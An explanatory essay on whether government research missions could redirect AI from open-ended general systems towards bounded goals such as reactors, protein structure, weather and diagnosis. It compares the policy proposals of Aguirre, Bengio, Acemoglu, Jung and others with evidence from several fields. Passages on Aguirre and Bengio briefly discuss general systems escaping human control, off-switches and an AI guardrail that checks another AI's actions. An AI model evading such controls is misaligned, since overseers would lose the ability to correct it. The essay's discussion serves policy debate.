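# Can Public Research Missions Steer AI Away from Open-Ended Generality?

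## What it would mean to redirect AI with a public mission

A public research mission is a government programme that sets a goal, usually with a deadline, and organises funding and partners to reach it. The Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, is the usual example. Governments have since set missions for clean energy, health and transport, and some economists, AI researchers and campaigners now want them for AI. They hope that public funding and purchasing would draw AI research towards defined goals, such as cheaper nuclear reactors or better diagnosis, and away from open-ended generality, which is the aim of building systems that can do any intellectual task, with no defined endpoint.

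Companies pursue that aim through general-purpose models, which learn from broad data, such as text from across the internet, and which people then use for many unrelated tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write software, translate letters and explain tax rules, though nobody built them specifically for any of these jobs. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A specialised system is one that its makers build and train for a single task or field. The best-known example is probably AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter.

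### What counts as a mission

The economist Mariana Mazzucato (2018) observed in *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union*, a report for the European Commission, that innovation has a direction as well as a rate. Simply funding more research raises the rate, while a mission should also change what the research is about. Mazzucato places missions between broad challenges, such as conserving the oceans, and single projects. Her example is an ocean free of plastic, which many projects could serve, from new materials to ways of collecting waste. Her later work is more assertive about the state's role. In *Directing growth*, Mazzucato (2025) wrote that industrial policy should shape markets as well as repair their failures.

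She gives five criteria for choosing a mission. It should matter to a large part of society. It should have a clear target and a time limit. The target must be either binary, such as reaching the Moon and returning, or a number, such as a percentage cut in emissions against a baseline. The research should be ambitious but feasible, so that people attempt work they would otherwise leave alone, which she calls additionality. The mission should involve several disciplines and industries, and it should leave room for several solutions.

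The last of these criteria fits AI awkwardly. Mazzucato wants governments to choose the problem and leave the means open, and she rules out missions that a single technology could achieve. A programme to redirect AI, however, chooses the technology in advance. If new maintenance rules turned out to be the cheapest way to cut a reactor's running costs, a mission of Mazzucato's kind would fund those rules and redirect no AI research.

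The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has studied missions since 2019. In OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies*, its analysts counted 241 active missions in 2025. OECD analysts sort mission policies into five types:

- Overarching frameworks, in which a government aligns many ministries and existing programmes behind a few national goals.
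- Challenge-based programmes, in which an agency pays for concrete solutions to a specific problem.
- Ecosystem-based programmes, in which a government lets groups of firms, universities and others write and carry out the agenda.
- Organisational missions, which a university, agency or research institute uses to steer its own work.
- Place-based missions, which local authorities and their partners run.

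A goal such as a cheaper reactor mostly fits the challenge-based type of mission, which the OECD considers suited to narrow scientific or technological bottlenecks. But OECD analysts doubt that a government needs a full mission for a single new technology, and suggest that an ordinary high-risk research programme could do better. They also found that missions are much looser in practice than in theory. Fewer than 40% of the net-zero missions they examined had concrete and measurable targets, and some mission managers thought it better to start with imperfect targets than to spend months negotiating exact ones.

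Missions fund work in several ways. Grants pay researchers in advance, whether or not they succeed, though Mazzucato would release the money in stages as they reach milestones. In innovation procurement, a government buys a product that does not yet exist, or pays for its development as the likely customer. In an inducement prize, a sponsor promises a reward for the first or best solution to a stated problem. An advance market commitment, which resembles both procurement and a prize, is a binding promise to buy a future product at a set price if it meets a set specification.

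### Three meanings of "bounded"

A bounded goal is an objective in a named field with a test that shows when someone has met it. The word "bounded" causes confusion when people apply it to a system, because they may mean the field the system works in, how much it acts without supervision, or how much computation went into it. A system can be limited in one of these ways but not the others.

The breadth of an AI system's field and its degree of autonomy can easily vary independently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, put generality and autonomy on separate scales. Their autonomy scale has six levels, from a system that acts only as its principal (the person or organisation it works for) dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. They profile a Waymo taxi, which drives through a city without a human driver but can do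 nothing else, and ChatGPT-3.5, which could discuss almost any subject but did nothing between questions.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to its generality. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models. To help identify these models, the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives an indicative threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in training, for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones. But the Commission allows that some models above the lower threshold may not be general, and that some below it may be. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model built only for weather forecasting, transcription or gaming falls outside the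 category even above 10^23. A cap on computation would therefore restrict some large weather models and miss some smaller general-purpose ones.

A project with a narrow goal can still produce AI with broad uses. The US Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to energy, science and national security, has a reactor project called Prometheus. The department describes AI agents that coordinate engineering, licensing, manufacturing and construction, run physics simulations and learn from each project. These agents are meant for nuclear power, but managing a licence application and a building site takes skills that carry over to many other fields.

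### Three goals against the definition

Predicting protein structures easily meets the definition. The field is clearly defined, and a laboratory can score any prediction against a structure it has measured but not yet published. Someone still has to choose the proteins and decide how accurate the predictions must be. Public research had already done much of the groundwork. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a collection of structures that began at a US national laboratory.

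Halving a reactor's operating costs is also a bounded goal, but the test for it needs more work. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* calls for at least doubling the speed of reactor schedules and cutting operating costs by more than 50%, but gives neither a baseline plant nor a date. IFP holds this goal up as a model for the mission's 26 challenges, many of which have no number attached. The Prometheus project's own targets are to speed up design and licensing work tenfold and manufacturing threefold, which is then supposed to let the industry halve its timelines and costs. The project could hit both targets before any reactor became cheaper to run.

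The headline aim of the Genesis Mission, to double "the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade" (Department of Energy, 2025), fails as a mission. It has a number and a deadline, but it covers every field and has no agreed unit. Papers, patents and new drugs per dollar would give different answers. In Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026), the mission's director, Darío Gil, spoke of the next ten years, which taken literally would move the deadline from 2035 to 2036. OECD analysts consider aims such as "strengthening the research system" generally unsuitable for missions. An AI system that raised productivity in every science would also be close to the open-ended generality that a mission was supposed to lead away from.

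### Redirection, addition and acceleration

A mission can reach its goal and still leave the direction of AI as it was, or even push it the other way. Redirection means that effort moves from general systems to bounded goals, so that less goes into generality than would have gone otherwise. Addition means that new effort goes to bounded goals while work on general systems continues unchanged. In the remaining case, acceleration, the mission's money or data speeds up general systems. (The OECD calls narrow, closely managed programmes "acceleration missions", an unrelated use of the word.)

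An example shows how one budget can produce any of the three. Suppose a frontier developer would spend $1,000 million next year on general systems and nothing on reactors. The government offers $20 million a year for reactor work. That sum is realistic, since Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) put the Prometheus award at $60 million over three years. The other figures are invented.

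In the first version, the developer cannot find more suitable engineers, so it moves a team that costs $20 million from its general models to the reactor and leaves the old posts empty. The government now pays the team, and the developer keeps the saved wages as cash. In the second version, engineers are available, so the developer hires a new team with the public money and leaves its other work unchanged. In the third, the developer spends $12 million of the public money on improving its general-purpose model at long engineering tasks and only $8 million on reactor data and software. Every other customer of the model also benefits from the $12 million improvement.

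| Outcome | General systems ($ million) | Reactor work ($ million) | Reactor share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mission | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Redirection | 980 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Addition | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Acceleration | 1,012 | 8 | 0.8% |

Detecting redirection requires estimating what the developer would have done without the mission. The reactor might get cheaper in all three versions, so success at that goal is not evidence of redirection. The share of spending is not much better evidence, since it rounds to 2.0% under both redirection and addition. Total spending over time can also mislead. If the developer had been on course to spend $1,400 million on general systems the year after, a mission that diverted $20 million would leave $1,380 million, and an observer would see rapid growth and conclude that the mission had diverted nothing.

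The same caution applies to crowding in, economists' term for public money raising private research spending in the same field. (Crowding out is when public money displaces private spending.) If the developer added $30 million of its own to the reactor work, that would be crowding in, but it would be redirection only if the money came out of the budget for general systems. If the money came from new investment, it would be a larger addition.

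A public mission could accelerate general-purpose AI instead of redirecting it. The Department of Energy's *One Year of the Genesis Mission* presents the programme as a way to harness "Super Intelligence" for energy, science and security, a term that does not suggest specialised tools. IFP, however, expects many of the tasks in the programme's 26 challenges to require custom models, because off-the-shelf language models will not be enough. It also warns that building a general AI platform for science is a different job from solving specific challenges, and that the department has yet to decide which comes first. The platform seems more likely to accelerate general-purpose AI, though much depends on who builds the models and who may use them afterwards.

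### The argument in five premises

The claim that missions can steer AI away from open-ended generality rests on a chain of five premises.

1. Developers can meet bounded goals without building open-ended general systems. If they cannot, a mission that succeeds will also have paid for generality.
2. Public programmes can change the direction of private research. If firms take the money for work they had already planned, the mission changes nothing.
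3. Public programmes have enough weight in AI to do so. What worked in a field where the state was the main funder may not work in one where, as IFP points out, industry has put over $100 billion into new data centres.
4. The mission keeps its goal. A programme that begins with reactors and ends with a general platform has redirected nothing, however faithfully its partners followed it.
5. Frontier developers move effort and do not merely add it. If they only add, the public gets its cheaper reactor and work on general systems continues as before.

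The argument holds only if all five premises are true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give the conclusion only about a 33% chance (0.8^5). The premises are probably not independent, though. A government with a large enough budget to satisfy the third would also find it easier to satisfy the fifth, for instance by hiring away engineers whom the developers could not replace. A mission may still be worth its cost if a premise is false, since cheap electricity is useful whatever happens to general systems.

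The fifth premise matters because missions rely on incentives rather than prohibitions. An enforced law against training models above a certain size would reduce work on general systems even if every developer objected, whereas a developer that ignores a prize loses only the prize. Governments can combine the two approaches, and the OECD definition of a mission policy includes regulatory measures alongside research funding. A mission that came with a limit on general systems might well shift effort, but the limit would cause part of the shift, so the result could not count as evidence that grants, purchasing and prizes work alone.

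## The case for giving AI bounded goals

The people who want to redirect AI disagree about what is wrong with its current course. Some campaigners fear that general systems will escape human control, while a group of AI researchers considers generality too vague to be a goal. Several economists object that companies are building AI to replace workers, and a British think tank wants more AI used to solve public problems. A mission that satisfied one of these groups could easily disappoint the others.

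### Danger from a combination of properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he asks governments to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for what companies aiming at open-ended generality are trying to build. Its executive summary defines AGI by its autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A full AGI would match or exceed the most capable people in all three.

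Aguirre sees little danger in autonomy, generality or high capability alone. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* gives the example of a program that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. AlphaGo, which beat leading players of the board game Go, is very capable at one thing. Systems with two of the properties, such as a highly capable general model that only answers questions, are more useful and riskier. A system with all three could replace a person outright. Aguirre thinks people could not control such systems once they surpassed human ability, because nobody could understand or predict them.

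Aguirre would keep what he calls "Tool AI", which includes specialised systems. A tool can also be general if people make the important decisions and any autonomous part comes with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. He expects such tools to provide almost everything people want from AI, though whether they are technically sufficient is a separate question. He points out that nuclear physics already has physicists, who can use powerful tools without needing an AI colleague.

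Missions are only a small part of this plan. Aguirre proposes an "Apollo project" for controllable AI, but most of it would build safeguards, such as security features in chips and mathematical proofs that an off-switch works. Only one item, a national programme of AI for science run by the Department of Energy and two other agencies, resembles the Genesis Mission.

Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes a legal cap of 10^27 operations on the computation that goes into any model's output, a hundred times the level at which the EU presumes a model to be among the most advanced. A second cap would limit how fast models run. Aguirre also wants licences for the most capable systems, and strict liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once, which means that developers would pay for harm even if they had not been negligent. A developer could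 escape strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. This exemption would probably push companies towards bounded goals more strongly than a grant could, since it would apply to every product, not only those a government had paid for. Aguirre concedes that computation is a crude proxy for risk, and that the caps may have to fall as algorithms improve.

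### Broad knowledge without agency

Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop deep learning, the technique behind current AI, shares Aguirre's fear of autonomous systems but would give up only their autonomy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One component generates theories that could account for the available data. Another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities, so that disagreement among plausible theories shows up as uncertainty.

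If an engineer asked whether a new alloy would crack after 20 years inside a reactor, a Scientist AI would weigh competing theories of how the metal ages and might put the chance at 15%. It would not order a test or redesign the part. The engineer could ask the same system about a vaccine, because only its agency is bounded, not its knowledge. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if that chance was too high.

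The boundary could be hard to maintain. A user could turn the question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking for the best next step and having ordinary software carry it out. The design includes no tax, liability rule or cap on computation that would prevent this. A government could fund Scientist AI as a mission, but its success would move research away from autonomy without curbing the pursuit of generality.

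### AGI as a poor research goal

Some critics of AGI make no prediction of catastrophe. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the idea makes it harder for researchers to choose worthwhile goals. The sixteen authors, some of whom work at Google and the AI company Hugging Face, describe six traps:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word for different goals.
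- **Supercharging bad science:** vague concepts make claims hard to test.
- **Presuming value-neutrality:** researchers present political or ethical choices as technical ones.
- **Goal lottery:** luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal that its merits do not justify.
- **Generality debt:** researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions they will have to make anyway.
- **Normalized exclusion:** many communities and academic disciplines get no say in the goals.

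Companies still disagree about what AGI means. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports that Microsoft associates it with matching human performance at all tasks, while Google requires this for only most cognitive tasks. OpenAI defines it as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The most exact threshold came from leaked documents about an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which reportedly set it at $100 billion in profits. That goal has an endpoint, but it measures commercial success.

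Generality debt takes its name from technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. For example, a hospital might buy a general model for "clinical support" without deciding whether it should read scans or draft discharge letters. The hospital would not know which errors to count or how many to accept, and would have to decide both after its doctors had come to depend on the model. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a related problem, that engineers cannot easily test a system under standard operating conditions if its makers advertise it for every environment. A bounded goal forces these decisions early because someone must name the field and the test before the work starts.

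The goal lottery builds on the "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds because it happens to suit the available computer chips. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because chips suited to parallel processing had become widely available. Researchers had neglected it for decades, for reasons that proved mistaken, while industry invested in expert systems, which followed hand-written rules. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see a similar lottery in definitions of AGI that rest on economic value. Companies adopt the goal for the prospect of profit, which is not evidence that it is good science or good for society.

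The same history should worry supporters of missions. A ministry that took the best industry advice in the 1980s might well have set a mission for expert systems. Public goals can also be chosen for reasons other than merit, for instance because a reactor would bring jobs to an influential politician's district. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose to reduce the danger by pursuing many specific goals and spreading computing resources more evenly among them. That favours a portfolio, such as the Genesis Mission's 26 challenges, over a single moonshot. They address their demands to researchers and ask for no caps, taxes or liability rules. They also admit that a better account of AGI might avoid some of the traps.

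### AI that makes workers more valuable

*Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026), an article in *Nature*, calls for dropping AGI and for "pro-worker" AI instead. The economist Daron Acemoglu is the best-known advocate of pro-worker AI. People learn from a few examples, from trial and error and from one another, while machines find patterns in very large datasets. Acemoglu (2026) therefore concludes that the two are more likely to complement than to replace each other.

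Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They imagine two AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides an untrained person through each repair, so airlines no longer have to pay for expertise. The other recommends tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who can then take on harder problems. Both tools could make maintenance cheaper, but only the second makes the mechanic's training more valuable.

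Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that companies may neglect such tools, even productive ones, because a firm can gain from replacing workers even when this makes production less efficient. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a product earns $100 million a year, of which skilled workers get $40 million and the owners $60 million. Automation does the job slightly worse and lowers the total to $90 million, but it cuts the workers' share to $20 million, so the owners now get $70 million. Acemoglu and his co-authors cite evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. They also blame the neglect of these tools on the AI field's attachment to AGI and on the business models of leading developers, who already know how to sell automation software.

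The three economists acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates of how much pro-worker AI the market fails to supply, and that they rely on anecdotal evidence. Their remedies draw on the theory of directed technical change, in which expected profits steer what firms invent.

The economists would start with health care and education, where governments already pay much of the cost. Agencies could set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, buy tools that meet those goals, and change what public insurance pays for. The economists call the public the majority stakeholder in both sectors, although by their own figures government insurance covers 43% of US health spending. They cite a 2009 law whose payments and penalties helped raise the share of American hospitals with electronic health records from about 10% to nearly all in under a decade. The law is good evidence that public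 money can spread a technology, but weaker evidence that it can change what companies invent, because electronic records already existed.

Research grants are another of their nine policy directions, alongside tax reform, stronger competition and protection for workers' expertise. In a July 2026 essay, Acemoglu called for subsidised demonstration projects to show that pro-worker tools can succeed. A Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), lists the measures that would accompany them: equal tax rates on labour and capital, a tax on digital advertising to weaken dominant companies, and markets for high-quality data from experts.

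The economist Joshua Gans complained that he could not tell from the February paper what pro-worker AI was. One of the paper's own examples supports him. The US patent office gave its examiners an AI tool that finds similar documents. Acemoglu and his co-authors tentatively class it as pro-worker, but add that it might just save labour if it only helped examiners do the same work faster. An official awarding a grant could not know in advance which would happen. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects more broadly that millions of business decisions determine a technology's effect on jobs, and that governments cannot plan the result.

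Redirection faces another difficulty, because Acemoglu and his co-authors describe pro-worker AI as a different vision for using technology, not a fundamentally distinct technology. A frontier developer's general-purpose model could therefore run the mechanic's assistant, and the policy could succeed without reducing work on general systems.

### Missions for the use of AI

The plan closest to a pure mission policy comes from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank. In *The new politics of AI*, Carsten Jung (2025) argues that governments have policies to speed AI up and to make it safe, but few to decide what it is for. He calls this missing kind of policy "directionism". He uses the car as a warning. Planners rebuilt cities such as Los Angeles around it before anyone had thought through the effects on social life, and the roads were later difficult to undo.

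Jung's main example is disease prevention. British health AI companies concentrate on diagnosis, treatment and efficiency, while few work on preventing illness. A government might set a mission to raise healthy life expectancy by ten years by 2035, and divide it into smaller targets for food and childhood health. It would then steer companies with research funding, public purchasing and conditions on the use of public infrastructure. Jung would leave areas such as customer service to existing regulation. Where nobody yet knows what society should want, as with AI companions, he would slow the release of products and study their effects. He does not propose a cap on computation or a new liability rule.

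Directionism has a practical advantage for countries without frontier developers. Britain cannot decide what American companies train, but it can influence how its own hospitals use the models, because AI creates value there only in combination with local data, skills and infrastructure. But this leaves the models unchanged. Jung thinks that policy debate already focuses too much on models, and he also wants public money for high-risk research that could produce "breakthrough models". A prevention mission of this kind would most likely be a case of addition, and the research funding could even speed up the development of general systems.

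### How the proposals would judge one project

The differences matter in practice when a government has to decide what to fund. For example, under the plan for the Genesis Mission's Prometheus project, AI agents would coordinate the licensing and construction of reactors. The table shows how agents of this kind would likely be judged under each proposal.

| Proposal | Tools besides missions | Would the reactor agents qualify? |
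|---|---|---|
| Tool AI (Aguirre) | Caps on computation, strict liability, licences | Only with guaranteed limits on what they can do |
| Scientist AI (Bengio) | None in the design itself | No, because they act, though a Scientist AI could check their actions |
| Many specific research goals (Blili-Hamelin) | None; researchers change their own practice | Yes, as one goal among many |
| Pro-worker AI (Acemoglu) | Taxes, competition policy, data markets | Only if engineers' skills become more valuable |
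| Directionism (Jung) | Existing regulation, slower release of some products | Yes, if cheaper power is a public goal |

Aguirre, Acemoglu and Jung each pair public funding with other tools. Scientist AI and the call for many research goals include no such tools, but both are proposals about how to do research rather than plans for government missions. Of the three policy plans, Aguirre's has the strongest means of reducing work on general systems and relies least on missions. Jung gives missions the largest role but does not try to reduce work on general systems.

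### The case against redirection

Robert D. Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects to making social missions the organising principle of innovation policy. In *Mission-oriented innovation or mission-enabled innovation?*, he argues that missions divert scarce public research money to social concerns from its traditional purpose of raising growth and keeping a country's industries competitive. Supporters of missions promise that the economy will gain as well, but Atkinson finds little evidence of this. He asks whether a strategy for AI and robotics or one for cleaner oceans would do more for European growth, and considers the answer obvious. His argument has become more influential as governments' priorities change. OECD analysts report growing pressure on missions to show tangible results while governments turn towards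 competitiveness, strategic autonomy and defence.

Atkinson does accept missions that both solve a social problem and build strong industries, and gives cheaper housing construction as an example. A cheaper reactor would probably pass this test, since every factory uses electricity and a successful design could be exported. Jung's prevention mission would be less likely to pass. But Atkinson is writing about ordinary missions. Redirecting AI could cost more than he describes, because it would take engineers away from one of a country's most valuable industries.

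Supporters of general systems also argue that generality will bring the largest benefits soonest. Someone who builds a separate tool for each disease must choose the diseases in advance and start again each time, whereas an improvement to a general system helps with all of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Coding already offers some support for this optimism. Fletcher and Khan report that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said its general-purpose model, Claude, was as capable as the company's top engineers. Even Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that really large productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI". He doubts that AGI is near, but anyone who expects it soon could take his remark as a reason to hurry.

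The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that a vague enough promise can justify any downside. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who defended the energy use of data centres by arguing that people are badly organised to solve climate change and that AGI has a better chance. The institute responds that solving climate change also requires political will and international cooperation, which no AI system will supply.

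Aguirre admits that some cures will take longer without AGI, and he calls this a real drawback. But he argues that if people wait until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still get the benefits, whereas a disaster caused by haste could be permanent.

Whether he is right depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose that AGI would bring the same extra benefit each year for H years, that building it now carries a probability p of losing all of it, and that a delay of D years would remove the risk. Building now gives an expected (1 − p) × H years of benefit, and waiting gives H − D. Waiting is therefore better if p is greater than D/H. For a 20-year delay and a horizon of 1,000 years, any risk above 2% justifies waiting. For someone who counts only the next 40 years, perhaps because they are already ill, the risk would have to exceed 50%. The threshold falls if a disaster would also kill people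 who would otherwise have lived, and rises if waiting leaves some of the risk in place.

The remaining objection is that if one government redirects its companies towards bounded goals and its rival does not, the rival gains power. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The argument for racing to AGI is that nobody knows which technologies will decide a future conflict or dominate a future market. A country with the best general system can turn it to whatever becomes important, whereas specialised systems make a country strong only in the fields it chose.

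This objection grows stronger the more a mission redirects work away from general AI. A programme that only adds reactor research leaves a country's general systems intact and barely sets the country back in the race, but it also redirects nothing. Aguirre answers that AGI would take power away from whichever country built it, so there is nothing to win. His plan still requires the United States and China each to reach that conclusion, and then to agree on limits that both can verify. Grants and prizes in one country could not produce such an agreement.

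## Whether bounded goals can be reached without general systems

The first premise in the argument for redirection is that developers can meet bounded goals without building open-ended general systems. Aguirre relies on this premise, and points out on the Keep The Future Human site that some of the most capable AI systems, such as those for scientific prediction, speech and games, are narrow. He is right about proteins and the weather, but in mathematics general-purpose models have overtaken the specialised ones.

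The premise allows missions to use existing general-purpose models. A hospital, for example, can draft its discharge letters with one, without anyone having to build a more general model. The premise fails when a goal requires better general models than today's, because the mission would then have to wait for them or help pay for them.

### Proteins and weather

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, which made the program famous in 2020, starts from the order of the amino acids and looks up related proteins in other species. Two positions that tend to mutate together across species probably touch in the folded protein. The program combines such hints with patterns from structures that laboratories had measured, then outputs a position for each atom and an estimate of how reliable each part of the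 prediction is. John Jumper and colleagues (2021) reported in *Nature* a typical error of about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entrant in the CASP contest, which tests such programs on unpublished structures, had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms.

Drug designers also want to know where a drug molecule would attach to the protein, and how firmly. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the position but not the binding strength. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), AlphaFold 3 beat two popular programs on 428 pairs of proteins and molecules. A prediction counted as correct if it came within two ångströms of the measured position. The makers of Boltz-2, an open-source rival, trained it on 1.2 million measurements of binding strength.

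AlphaFold 3 does worse on molecules and proteins unlike those in its training data. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, says its new system is more than twice as accurate on the least familiar cases. It also says the system predicts binding strength better than the best physics-based simulations, at a fraction of the time and cost. The company reported the first gain only as a ratio, so accuracy could have risen from 10% to over 20% or from 40% to over 80%. The progress came from another specialised system.

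Specialized AI systems have also improved weather forecasting. Weather services traditionally use supercomputers to solve equations for how air moves. GraphCast, another Google DeepMind system, instead learned from 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, then repeats the step with its own predictions until it reaches ten days. Remi Lam and colleagues (2023) reported in *Science* that GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and needed less than a minute on a single AI chip. Its successor, GenCast, produces many possible 15-day forecasts to show how uncertain the outlook is. Each forecast takes about eight minutes on one chip. Ilan Price and colleagues (2024) found GenCast better than the leading European system of this kind on 97% of measures.

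The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own machine-learned model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. The Centre estimates that the learned model uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast. However, learned models still take their starting conditions from the physics-based system, and they share AlphaFold's weakness with unfamiliar cases. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the physics-based forecast still did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the events people most need a warning about.

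Proteins and weather suit specialised systems for similar reasons. In both fields, public institutions spent decades building a large archive in a consistent format. A computer can score each prediction against what a laboratory or weather station later measures. The form of the question also stays the same, so a forecaster gains little from a system trained on unrelated subjects such as law. Many fields lack at least one of these advantages, and IFP cautions that some areas of science still have neither the data nor the instruments that AI would need.

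General-purpose models have recently begun to learn protein folding. In *RumiFold*, Lu and Bau (2026) trained a chat model to predict structures from its own internal states. RumiFold is about as accurate as SimpleFold, a dedicated program with a deliberately simple design. It can also describe in words what a protein probably does, which AlphaFold cannot. The lead of specialised systems therefore looks less permanent than it did a year ago, although this result does not show that a chat model can match AlphaFold 3 or its successors.

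Other attempts have gone less well. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, connected a general-purpose model to SimpleFold's structure-predicting component. The combination scored lower on long proteins, and the protein training reduced the model's score on 350 general-knowledge questions from 77.4% to 70.3%. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) reports that the most capable general models, with no special training, label parts of a protein far better than chance. But their wrong answers are worded as confidently as their correct ones, and the researchers did not compare the models with specialised tools.

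### Mathematics

Mathematics has an even clearer measure of success than protein structure, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The field therefore looked ideal for specialised systems, and they led it for a while.

Google DeepMind ran two specialised programs, the prover AlphaProof and the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AlphaProof wrote candidate proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check proofs, and learned from those that passed. Together the programs solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. One solution took minutes and others up to three days, while the pupils had two sessions of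 four and a half hours.

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, with general-purpose reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The models read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the pupils' time limit. Google DeepMind's model had some preparation for the contest, in the form of a collection of good solutions and some advice on Olympiad problems.

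In 2026 a general model helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge released a proof in November that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

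Specialised provers evidently did not stay ahead, even with a perfect score. This is probably partly because people have written far more mathematics in ordinary language than in Lean, so general models have more data to learn from. A proof can also take almost any form and borrow ideas from any branch of mathematics, so broad training helps with proofs in a way that it does not help with weather forecasts. Developers could also train general models by having them learn from answers that a computer can check, which had been the specialised provers' main advantage.

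The comparison was uneven because developers spent vastly more on general models than anyone spent on provers. A supporter of missions could argue that a specialised prover with the same funding might also have proved the Riemann hypothesis, though nobody has tested this. But a ministry that had set a mission in 2024 to build specialised provers would have backed the leading approach of the time and fallen behind within a year. If a government had frozen general models at their 2024 level, it would very likely still be waiting for the proof.

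One specialised part, Lean's checker, did remain. It checks only whether each step follows from the last, which is why mathematicians could trust a proof too long for anyone to read.

### Two kinds of medical work

Better diagnosis is one of the goals that supporters of missions mention most, and medicine offers evidence for both specialised and general models. Google built Med-PaLM 2 by training a general model further on medical material. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, then tested GPT-4, a general model with no extra medical training. GPT-4 scored about 81% with a simple prompt. Its score rose to 90.2%, above the specialised model's, when the team showed it similar solved questions, had it reason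 step by step, shuffled the answer options several times and took the most frequent answer. Exam scores are a poor substitute for results with real patients, but these two scores are from the same exam.

Reading mammograms (breast X-rays) always involves the same task, deciding whether an image shows signs of cancer, and hospitals have archives of such images with known outcomes. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that screening with a specialised AI system detected 29% more cancers than standard screening and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. The trial did not compare the system with a general-purpose model. Still, it shows that a government could set and meet a bounded goal in diagnosis without waiting for more general AI.

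### Sutton's bitter lesson

People who expect general systems to win everywhere often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), argues from the falling cost of computation. Researchers plan over a few years, in which computing power changes little, so they try to improve their programs by building in human knowledge of the subject. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile, computers become far more powerful, and methods that can use the extra power overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton thinks search and learning use it best.

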